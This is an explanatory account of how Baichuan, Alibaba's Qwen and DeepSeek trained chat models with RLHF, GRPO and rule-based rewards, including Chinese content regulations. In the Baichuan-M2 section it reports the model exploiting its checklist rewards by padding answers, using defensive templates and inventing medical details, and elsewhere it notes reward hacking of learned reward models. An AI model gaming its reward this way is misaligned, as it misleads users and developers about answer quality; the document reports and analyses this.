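A footnote in the Baichuan 2 report identifies Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang, Xuehai Pan, Mickel Liu, Juntao Dai, Ruiyang Sun and Yaodong Yang as members of Peking University. All except Zhang also co-wrote "BeaverTails". Five of them appear under the same names on "Safe RLHF", whose first author is "Josef Dai". This is almost certainly Juntao Dai, who gave the same e-mail address on "BeaverTails".

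Baichuan listed its authors alphabetically and did not say who had done what. It's reasonable to infer that the seven worked on RLHF or safety, since that was their field.

Baichuan's own safety training began before RLHF. Yang and colleagues filtered violence, pornography and hate speech out of the pretraining data. They also gave extra weight to several million web pages on subjects including law, policy and traditional virtues, which they thought represented positive values. For post-training, ten annotators with experience in internet security helped prepare about 1,000 examples. They then guided 50 outsourced workers in attacking the model, and these attacks produced 200,000 prompts.

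The researchers first used DPO with a small amount of labelled data to correct particular weaknesses. Then they ran PPO with a reward model that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. According to a chart in the report, the safety training made answers considerably less harmful and left helpfulness about the same, but the researchers did not measure the effects of DPO and PPO separately.

This description doesn't match Safe RLHF, which uses a separate model for each of the two aims and sets a limit on harm. "Integrates" could loosely describe combining two models, but Yang and colleagues mention neither a cost model nor a constraint. They also don't cite "Safe RLHF", which came out the following month. They acknowledge the group's influence only on a test of harmlessness, which they wrote was "inspired by" BeaverTails.

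Later documents do little to clarify the group's role. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives Baichuan as the team's affiliation and describes three stages: a system that improves users' prompts, supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment. The team released one model through an account called "PKU-Baichuan-MLSystemLab", which suggests a continuing link with the university but not necessarily with the same researchers. *Baichuan-Omni-1.5 Technical Report* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists none of the seven as contributors, but it covers a different kind of model, so their absence is only weak evidence that they had stopped working with the company.

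### Chinese law and "harmless" answers

Baichuan also had a legal reason to control what its chatbots wrote. In July 2023 the Chinese government issued rules, effective that August, for services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Article 4, in the translation Sidley published as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Azizi Search's online encyclopedia entry, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, lists further prohibitions on content that promotes discrimination, terrorism, violence, obscenity or unlawful false information.

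The government softened the rules after its first draft in April. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the draft would have required a safety review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version limited reviews to systems offered to the public, and called for companies to take effective measures rather than guarantee the result. A technical document for providers, available in translation as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, sets requirements for training data, the model and other safety measures.

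Training a model to be harmless is one way to meet such requirements. A reward model or cost model learns what counts as harmful from annotators' labels, and training then makes the chat model less likely to produce whatever they marked as harmful. The mathematics of Safe RLHF is the same whether annotators mark instructions for making a bomb or, because a company tells them to, criticism of the government.

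Baichuan's test of harmlessness included a category called "sensitive topics". Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts across seven categories, and the researchers expanded them to 70,000 with the help of a language model. These are the safety scores of five chat models:

| Model | Sensitive topics | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 87.1% | 97.5% |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 78.2% | 95.5% |
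| ChatGLM2-6B | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama 2-13B-Chat | 53.4% | 92.3% |

Sensitive topics account for nearly all of the larger Baichuan model's lead over Llama 2. In the other six categories, the two models score within about a percentage point of each other. But Baichuan wrote the test itself, and the researchers did not explain who graded the answers or what counted as a safe answer to a sensitive question.

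The scores are therefore suggestive evidence of content control at best. Yang and colleagues say the category covers racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between humans and AI. One example question is whether the model supports hegemonism, a term Chinese officials often use for domination by a great power. None of the published examples concerns Chinese domestic politics, and the report doesn't mention the Interim Measures. BeaverTails' politics category doesn't prove a connection either, because Ji and colleagues based their categories largely on earlier research, including Anthropic's. Still, any company that offered a chatbot to the Chinese public that autumn had to control the chatbot's political answers, whether or not its researchers were worried about misaligned AI.

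### From comparisons to medical checklists

Baichuan later turned to medicine, with *Baichuan-M1* (2025) and then a 32-billion-parameter model described in *Baichuan-M2* (2025). By then it was borrowing from other Chinese companies. It built M2 on a base model from Alibaba's Qwen team and distilled DeepSeek-R1, which was the main source of worked reasoning for supervised fine-tuning.

Baichuan trained M2 with reinforcement learning in three stages, using a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The model first answered questions with definite solutions, then answered open-ended medical questions, and finally talked to simulated patients based on real, anonymised records. In the last two stages, the reward came from a checklist written for each case. Clinicians chose and weighted the initial criteria, and Baichuan trained a model to generate more. A language model judged whether an answer met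 each criterion.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives the formula for the checklist score:

R_task = (sum of the weights of the criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

Suppose a checklist gives 8 points for asking about chest pain, 4 for asking about medication and −8 for prescribing a drug without checking for allergies. An answer that only asks about chest pain gets (8 + 8) / 20 = 0.8. If it also prescribes a drug without that check, the score falls to (0 + 8) / 20 = 0.4.

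Doctors decide what a good consultation includes, but the reward doesn't depend on people comparing answers, so this isn't RLHF in the strict sense. It also isn't a simple check against a known answer.

The M2 model learned to exploit its checklists. According to the M3 team, it became wordy, fell back on defensive templates and invented details because each checklist depended only on the question, which made it predictable. M2 also lacked the KL penalty that earlier developers had used against this kind of exploitation, though the team did not name that as a cause. For M3, a program looked for faults in high-scoring answers and drafted new criteria, which human experts reviewed. The team added a criterion when the model often violated it and retired it once the violations had almost stopped. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found in 2017 that feedback had to continue as the agent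 changed.

The team also had a second program break each answer into separate claims and check them against medical sources. The full reward is

R = R_task + λ(R_task) × R_fact

where R_fact is minus the weighted share of claims that the sources contradict or fail to confirm. As in Safe RLHF, λ sets the strength of a penalty, but here it depends on the checklist score of the individual answer. It is close to 0 for scores below 0.75 and close to 1 for scores above 0.95. If a fifth of an answer's weighted claims fail the check, the total reward is about 0.75 at either of those scores, so the better checklist result earns almost nothing. An answer with a low checklist score pays hardly any penalty for false claims. The team chose this deliberately, because a strict penalty from the start could have taught the model to give short, evasive answers.

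## Qwen: the most direct documented borrowing

Alibaba published its first Qwen report in September 2023, the same month as Baichuan's, and its researchers credited foreign work at almost every step of post-training. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an RLHF process that followed two papers, OpenAI's on InstructGPT and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. (Anthropic's Bai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, are a different team.) The report therefore documents a link between safety-motivated research and a Chinese chat model that would otherwise have to be inferred from dates or shared authors. It is weaker evidence that the borrowing mattered, because the first publicly downloadable Qwen chat models had probably not been through RLHF.

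### What Alibaba took

Some of Qwen's borrowing was unrelated to human feedback. The Qwen team pretrained base models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, using a modified version of Meta's LLaMA design. To divide text into tokens, the team started with the vocabulary OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added Chinese characters and words.

For supervised fine-tuning, annotators prepared conversations in natural language, a practice the team credited to the InstructGPT paper. The team left out examples made from templates because it thought they might limit what the model could do. OpenAI had found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on public collections of such examples helped less than fine-tuning it on answers from OpenAI's contractors. Alibaba's annotators also covered safety topics, including violence, bias and pornography.

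The team arranged these conversations in ChatML, a format from OpenAI's chat products. ChatML marks each turn as background instructions, the user's request or the assistant's answer. Without these markers, a language model would receive the conversation as one run of text and have more trouble telling requests from answers. During fine-tuning, the team counted prediction errors only on the assistant's turns, which trained the model to answer requests without also training it to write them. A developer can use ChatML without doing any RLHF.

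Bai and colleagues said they went on to RLHF because supervised fine-tuning might limit a model's creativity and its ability to handle new requests, and because it tended to overfit. They followed OpenAI in training a reward model and then using PPO, and in mixing pretraining text into PPO to reduce the alignment tax. They took preference model pretraining from Anthropic, in which the reward model learns from a large collection of comparisons before it trains on a smaller, more carefully annotated set.

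In practice, this procedure resembles InstructGPT much more than the 2017 experiments, in which people kept comparing clips while the agent learned. Alibaba did, however, collect some judgements of answers that Qwen wrote after RLHF. It called its two sets of comparisons "helpful-base" and "helpful-online", the same names Anthropic had used for its own.

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba wrote that OpenAI had gathered people's prompts through its platform and that others could not feasibly do the same. As an alternative, they used self-instruct, in which a language model writes new training examples after seeing a few, to teach Qwen to work with external tools. Rules and human annotators filtered out bad examples, and the team repeated the process until it had about 2,000 good ones for supervised training, most of them drafted by Alibaba's own model. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter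 chat model chose the right tool 98% of the time on Alibaba's own Chinese test, compared with 95% for GPT-4.

### How well the reward model predicted people's choices

The Qwen team tested its reward model after preference model pretraining and again after fine-tuning on Alibaba's own annotated comparisons. The percentages below show how often the model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred or, for the mathematics data, the answer labelled as better. Random guessing would give 50%.

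| Test data | After preference pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen helpful-base (answers from before RLHF) | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen helpful-online (includes answers from after RLHF) | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpful-base | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpful-online | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Stanford SHP (replies on Reddit) | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI PRM800K (steps in mathematics solutions) | 70.6% | 70.5% |

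Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on Qwen's helpful-base answers by 12 percentage points and lowered it on Anthropic's by 2.5. The researchers did not explain the drop, which probably occurred because the two training stages taught the model somewhat different standards. For the fine-tuning comparisons, Alibaba's annotators judged Qwen's answers under Alibaba's guidelines. As the model adapted to those judgments, it probably became somewhat worse at predicting the preferences of Anthropic's annotators.

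This doesn't explain why the model did so much better on Anthropic's data before fine-tuning. The Qwen Technical Report does not identify the comparisons used for pretraining. If they came largely from public English collections, they would have resembled Anthropic's data more than Alibaba's. Anthropic's pairs may also be easier to judge, since even after fine-tuning on Qwen's answers, the model was hardly more accurate on those than on Anthropic's pairs. The report describes the pretrained model's results as good generalisation to unfamiliar data, but they are less impressive if Anthropic's data resembled the pretraining comparisons.

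On Qwen's helpful-base answers, preference pretraining raised the reward model's accuracy from chance (50%) to 62.7%, and training on Alibaba's own annotations raised it to 74.8%. About half of the gain over chance appeared only after the company had paid for judgements of its own model's answers. The team did not report a reward model trained without the pretraining stage, which might have been just as accurate. Baichuan found that other companies' answers did not improve its reward model, which also suggests that a laboratory could take the method from abroad but needed its own comparisons to use it well.

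In both companies' data, the reward model was less accurate on the "online" set. The two answers in a pair may be closer in quality after RLHF, which makes the choice harder. Reinforcement learning also removes the faults that a reward model can already detect and leaves those it can't. Either way, the reward model is less reliable on the answers that training produces. The 2017 researchers tried to solve this problem by continuing to ask people for comparisons.

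### What Alibaba changed

The Qwen team put much of its own effort into choosing prompts for annotators. It classified requests with about 6,600 tags, while Baichuan's system had a little over 200 categories at its narrowest level. A request to fix a Python program that reads dates, for example, could have separate tags for the language, the task and the subject. An algorithm then picked a varied set of prompts that included difficult ones, so that annotators wouldn't receive hundreds of similar requests.

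Qwen models of several sizes generated the answers at different randomness settings. The researchers wanted clearly different answers because these are easier to annotate. Annotators scored each answer using a standard guideline, and the team made comparison pairs from the scores. This approach depends on annotators using the scale consistently, unlike the 2017 experiments, in which people chose directly between options.

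The reward model was the same size as the language model it was used to train, whereas OpenAI had used a much smaller one for its largest InstructGPT. In PPO, the team first trained only the value model for 50 steps so that it could adapt to the reward model. The language model then generated two answers to each prompt at once, which worked better than the alternatives in Alibaba's internal tests.

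Qwen's KL coefficient was 0.04, twice OpenAI's, but Alibaba also normalised its rewards, so the larger coefficient doesn't prove that the model stayed closer to its starting point.

During PPO, the team also had the model sample each token only from the most probable candidates, which together made up 90% of the total probability. This made the answers slightly less varied, but the reward rose faster and ended higher.

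Alibaba's results on the alignment tax differed somewhat from OpenAI's. OpenAI had found that a stronger KL penalty could not restore lost benchmark performance. With Alibaba's reward model, the penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not mathematics and code. Mixing in pretraining text could reduce the tax further, but only if the team used far more of it than of PPO data. Giving this text too much weight in training made the model learn less from the reward model, while too little weight made almost no difference. A developer who had read OpenAI's paper would still have had to work out this balance.

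### The test on 300 instructions

To test whether RLHF improved Qwen's answers, Bai and colleagues collected 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. They compared five models: supervised versions of Qwen with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter version after RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each instruction, three annotators ranked the models' answers by overall quality, including helpfulness, informativeness and validity. The researchers then counted each other model's wins, ties and losses against GPT-3.5.

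The 14-billion-parameter model did better after RLHF than before it, by what the researchers called "significant margins", although it remained behind GPT-4. This comparison can show a gain from RLHF because both versions use the same base model and supervised examples.

However, this is only one test of one model size in one language. The results are win rates against GPT-3.5, so they don't directly show how often people chose the RLHF answer over the supervised one. With 300 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The researchers did not report how often the three annotators agreed, or whether the RLHF model won partly by writing longer answers, as OpenAI's summarisers had. They called for a more extensive and rigorous assessment.

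The benchmark results are less useful for this question. Bai and colleagues suggested that Qwen's chat models outperformed others of similar size because of their post-training, but the base models were already ahead:

| Benchmark | Qwen-14B base | Qwen-14B-Chat | Baichuan 2-13B base | Baichuan 2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 66.3 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 72.1 | 71.7 | 59.0 | 56.7 |
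| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.3 | 59.3 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.3 | 43.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 |

The exception is programming, where Qwen's chat model scored nearly 12 points higher than the base model. The introduction to the Qwen report attributes the chat models' benchmark results to supervised fine-tuning, so this gain isn't evidence for RLHF.

### Which version people could download

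Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-7B-Chat in August 2023, Qwen-14B-Chat in September, and versions with 1.8 and 72 billion parameters on 30 November. In the accompanying README, the Qwen team described its chat models as based on "SFT and RLHF (not released yet)". The remark in parentheses most naturally means that the RLHF versions were still unavailable, since the same file linked to the chat models. It was still in the file after the November release.

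The scores support this reading. The downloadable 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 55.8 on MMLU, 59.7 on C-Eval, 50.3 on GSM8K and 37.2 on HumanEval, exactly as in the technical report. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores match too. Bai and colleagues also called the chat model "Qwen-Chat" and an improved version "Qwen-Chat-RLHF" in their diagram of the model family.

The open-weight models were almost certainly trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, although the Qwen team wrote on its blog that Qwen-Chat had been trained with "techniques like SFT and RLHF". That was a one-line overview of the project. The README was written for people deciding which files to download, so it is better evidence of how the released models were trained.

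Alibaba may have used RLHF in its commercial service. The README describes the models behind DashScope, the company's paid interface for developers, only as in-house versions without published details. But the Qwen-Chat models available for download in 2023 were trained on supervised examples. Alibaba, the laboratory that most clearly drew on the 2017 paper, thus released a competitive open chat model before it released one trained with RLHF.

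### From human scores to automatic checks

Alibaba kept using preference comparisons in later generations, but people supplied a shrinking part of the reward.

| Model | Training after SFT | What supplied the reward or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | PPO, on versions not openly released at first | A reward model trained on human annotators' scores |
| Qwen1.5 (February 2024) | DPO and PPO | Preference comparisons, plus a reward model for PPO |
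| Qwen2 (June 2024) | DPO on fixed pairs, then on new answers | Human rankings, AI-written pairs and a reward model |
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | DPO, then GRPO | Automatic checks for many DPO pairs; a reward model for GRPO |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on general requests | Automatic checks, a language model as judge and a reward model trained on human preferences |

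The Qwen1.5 models were the first open Qwen chat models that clearly had preference training. The Qwen team wrote in its announcement that it had used both DPO and PPO to align them with human preferences. One version of the model card listed only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so PPO may not have been used for every released model. According to the card, DPO improved the models' results in human evaluations but lowered their benchmark scores, an alignment tax that Alibaba had already encountered with a different algorithm.

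The team also relied less on people to measure the results. It considered human evaluation the best method but hard to scale up and reproduce, so it first used two tests in which advanced language models judge the answers. On one, MT-Bench, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 8.61 out of 10 over three runs. Such judges tend to favour long answers, but the team said Qwen1.5's answers were about as long as GPT-4's and shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. It also said users of Alibaba's website and app preferred most of the new models' answers, but gave no figures.

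With Qwen2, Alibaba explicitly tried to minimize human annotation. It first ran DPO on a fixed set of pairs of answers. Then the model wrote several new answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. This kept the pairs close to what the model was currently writing. For some safety examples, the researchers had language models write answers that followed or broke a set of principles, an idea they took from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People still had to write the principles, but they didn't have to compare the answers.

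The company trained Qwen2.5 on more than a million supervised examples, then applied DPO and finally GRPO. It used DPO for mathematics, programming, logic and following precise instructions, where reward models are often unreliable but a program can check many answers. If the model wrote two programs and only one passed its tests, that one became the preferred answer. DPO was designed for human preferences, but a developer can use it this way with pairs that no human has compared.

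The Qwen team then used GRPO, with scores from a reward model, to train for qualities that are harder to check, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. Both people and automated systems had labelled the reward model's training pairs, so this stage is partly RLHF in the strict sense.

Alibaba's researchers also warned about relying on benchmarks to choose a reward model. By 2024 there were several public benchmarks for reward models, similar to the accuracy table in the first Qwen report. The researchers found that tuning a reward model for one benchmark could make it worse on others, and that a higher score did not reliably produce a better language model after reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar at Fudan. The 74.8% accuracy from 2023 therefore shows that Alibaba's reward model had learned something about its annotators' preferences, but not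 how much the reward model improved Qwen.

Qwen3 can write out long reasoning before it answers, and Alibaba trained the largest models to do this mainly on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. After supervised training on worked solutions, it used reinforcement learning on nearly 4,000 such problems. Alibaba then trained the models to answer with or without the long reasoning, and ran a last stage of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. In that stage, it scored some answers by rules, such as whether they used the required format, and others by having a language model compare them with a reference answer. For open-ended requests with no reference answer, Alibaba still used a reward model trained on human preferences.

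Most of the smaller Qwen3 models skipped this sequence and learned from the larger ones by distillation. When Alibaba compared methods on the 8-billion-parameter model, it found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning and used about a tenth of the computing time. Human preferences could still influence these models, but only through answers and probabilities from a larger model that had already learned from those preferences.

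Alibaba may not have kept this mixture of rewards in later models. It released Qwen3-Max, a 2025 flagship model, without open weights, so outside researchers can't download and examine it as they could the first Qwen-Chat.

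## DeepSeek: from human preferences to checkable answers

The GRPO algorithm that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 came from DeepSeek, which published it in February 2024. Like its rivals, DeepSeek had started with preference comparisons. A year later it trained a model to reason without any human preferences, rewarding it only for answers a program could check. The table shows how the source of the reward changed.

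| Model | What training favoured | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (January 2024) | Helpful and harmless answers | Not stated |
| DeepSeekMath (February 2024) | Correct solutions | A reward model trained on automatic marks |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Correct mathematics and code, then helpful and safe answers | Reward models and rules |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Correct answers, and good answers to open-ended requests | Rules, a reward model and V3's own votes |
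| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | Correct answers in a set format | Rules and test programs |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | The same, plus consistent language, helpfulness and harmlessness | Rules, and reward models trained on V3's judgements and on safety labels |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Correct answers, completed tasks and good general answers | Rules, and a language model with criteria for each request |
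| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Skill in separate fields, which DeepSeek then merged | Rules and tests, and the model itself with written criteria |

DeepSeek LLM, the company's first general chat model, went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. DeepSeek's own chat models wrote the pairs of answers used for DPO. The company reported that DPO improved open-ended answers and made little difference on standard benchmarks. It did not identify who chose the better answer in each pair, so the preferences may not have come from humans.

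### How GRPO replaces the value model

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to reduce the computing resources that PPO needs. PPO compares the reward for each answer with the reward expected for that question, and the difference is called the advantage. A reward of 0.7 is good for a model that usually gets 0.3 on a question, but bad for one that usually gets 0.9.

In PPO, the value model supplies the expectation. It is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. Accurate estimates are also hard to make, because the value model has to predict the finished answer's score from every unfinished version, while the reward normally arrives only after the last token.

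For each token, PPO tries to increase

min(w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is the advantage, and w is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If an answer did better than expected, A is positive and the objective grows as the answer's tokens become more probable, but only until w reaches 1 + ε. OpenAI used the same limit on the size of each update for InstructGPT, with ε set at 0.2.

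GRPO keeps this formula and calculates A without a value model:

1. The language model writes a group of G answers to the same question.
2. A reward model or a program scores them, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

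4. Every token of answer i gets the advantage A_i.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. Two are correct and get a reward of 1; the other six are wrong and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

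If six of the eight had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result in a group has the larger effect. When all eight answers get the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhipu had dropped such prompts from ChatGLM's training for a similar reason.

GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. OpenAI had subtracted the penalty from the reward, while Shao and colleagues subtracted a separate term from the training objective. For each token this term is β times

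π_ref / π − ln(π_ref / π) − 1

where π is the token's probability under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under a reference model. The expression is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability, it comes to 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19.

DeepSeek later compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of a setting that governs how PPO calculates advantages, but nearly caught up after careful tuning. On this evidence, GRPO's main benefit is that it takes fewer resources to run and tune.

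### What reinforcement learning added to DeepSeekMath

Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already trained for mathematics. They had started with a DeepSeek model trained on code and continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. They then fine-tuned it on 776,000 problems with worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, they used about 144,000 of those problems and had the model write 64 answers to each.

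| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with worked examples in the prompt | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO added about five percentage points on each test, less than supervised fine-tuning had. The training questions were all in English, but the score on CMATH, a Chinese test of school mathematics, also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

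The reward in these experiments was partway between human feedback and a direct check. A rule marked solutions right or wrong by their final answers, the researchers trained a reward model on those marks, and that model scored answers during GRPO. The procedure kept RLHF's learned reward model but didn't use people to compare answers. Shao and colleagues argued that GRPO suited reward models particularly well because both work by comparing answers to the same question.

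To keep the reward model reliable as the language model changed, the researchers tried retraining it on the language model's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data. This improved the results significantly, especially the first time. The retraining resembles the continuing feedback of the 2017 experiments, except that the feedback came from automatic marking instead of people.

DeepSeek used a smaller model to find out which parts of the training mattered. The simplest alternative to GRPO was to have the model write solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. This worked better when the solutions came from the latest version of the model than from the original supervised model. GRPO did better than either version. Unlike fine-tuning on correct solutions, it also makes wrong answers less probable, and it adjusts each update to the size of the reward.

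Shao and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to solve new problems. They had it write several solutions to each problem, both before and after GRPO. After GRPO, the most common answer was correct more often, but the chance that at least one solution was correct did not rise. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct solutions it could already produce, rather than improving its fundamental abilities. OpenAI had suggested much the same about InstructGPT.

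### V2 and V3: the model as its own judge

DeepSeek brought GRPO into its general chat models with DeepSeek-V2. It first trained V2 on mathematics and code, using a reward model trained on compiler results and known answers. In a second stage, it combined separate reward models for helpfulness and safety with a set of rules. DeepSeek's report on V2 describes better open-ended answers after this stage, but also lower scores on some standard benchmarks, an effect known as the alignment tax.

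DeepSeek-V3 was much larger, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It too went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rules to set the reward when a program could check the answer. For other requests, it used a reward model built from V3's own supervised version. The training data for this reward model included the reasons for each judgement as well as the score, which DeepSeek said reduced the risk of reward hacking.

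For open-ended requests, DeepSeek also had V3 vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback. In its report, DeepSeek calls this "the constitutional AI approach" and cites Anthropic's paper, which used the method to reduce harm. DeepSeek instead emphasised that V3 did significantly better in subjective evaluations.

### R1-Zero and rewards without human preferences

DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025 and described them in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

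DeepSeek gave the model a short template that told it to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer as instructed.

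At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human contestants.

The model's answers also became much longer. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't directly depend on any of these habits. They presumably became more common because answers that contained them were more often correct. At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

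Guo and colleagues did without human judgements partly because a mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't need a person to decide which of two solutions is better. They had also found that learned reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs and took a lot of computing power to retrain. They left out supervised fine-tuning because they thought human solutions might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. According to the supplement, worked solutions written by people often omit the steps in which the writer checks or reconsiders something.

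Zheng and colleagues at Fudan skipped supervised fine-tuning in 2023 and failed, but they used a learned reward model and a base model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of V3. Either difference could explain why R1-Zero succeeded, and DeepSeek's experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* acknowledges that V3's base model had also been pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not added such answers deliberately. They thought pretraining on this data had enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason much better without human preferences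 during post-training, but not that it can do so without examples of human reasoning.

People still did a great deal of the work behind the reward. The questions DeepSeek used for reasoning included:

- 26,000 mathematics problems with a definite answer
- 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 real software bugs, with tests
- 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, nearly half of them in chemistry
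- 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by computer

People had to write most of these questions and work out the answers, but unlike in RLHF, they didn't have to look at anything the model wrote. The method depends heavily on the kind of question. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

### Turning R1-Zero into an assistant

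R1-Zero reasoned well, but it had faults that would have irritated chatbot users and that its accuracy reward did not penalize. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It did poorly at writing and general questions, and after reasoning it gave only the final answer, without the explanation a user might expect.

To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it in four stages:

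1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct and tidy. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language.
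3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model from the second stage had solved correctly. The other 200,000 covered subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, and partly came from V3's supervised data.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests together, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

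The language reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If the question was in Chinese and 90 out of 100 words in the reasoning were Chinese, the reward was 0.9. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but the researchers kept it because people found the result more readable.

In the supplement, DeepSeek called its motives for the first stage "primarily product-driven", explaining that users tend to find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking aloud. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero did. The researchers warned that this style could lead people to trust the model too much. They added that the lively reasoning mostly reflected DeepSeek's choices, not human-like intelligence.

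Guo and colleagues wrote that the reward models in the fourth stage were meant to capture human preferences, but DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, made the comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers showed it each pair of answers four times, in random order, because a language model may favour whichever answer it sees first. They averaged the four verdicts, dropped pairs with no clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. They then trained the helpfulness model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. Because the feedback came from an AI, this was not RLHF in the strict sense.

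The harmlessness model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It scored each answer on its own rather than comparing two. It scored the full response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, so it is possible to see roughly what each one changed:

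| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

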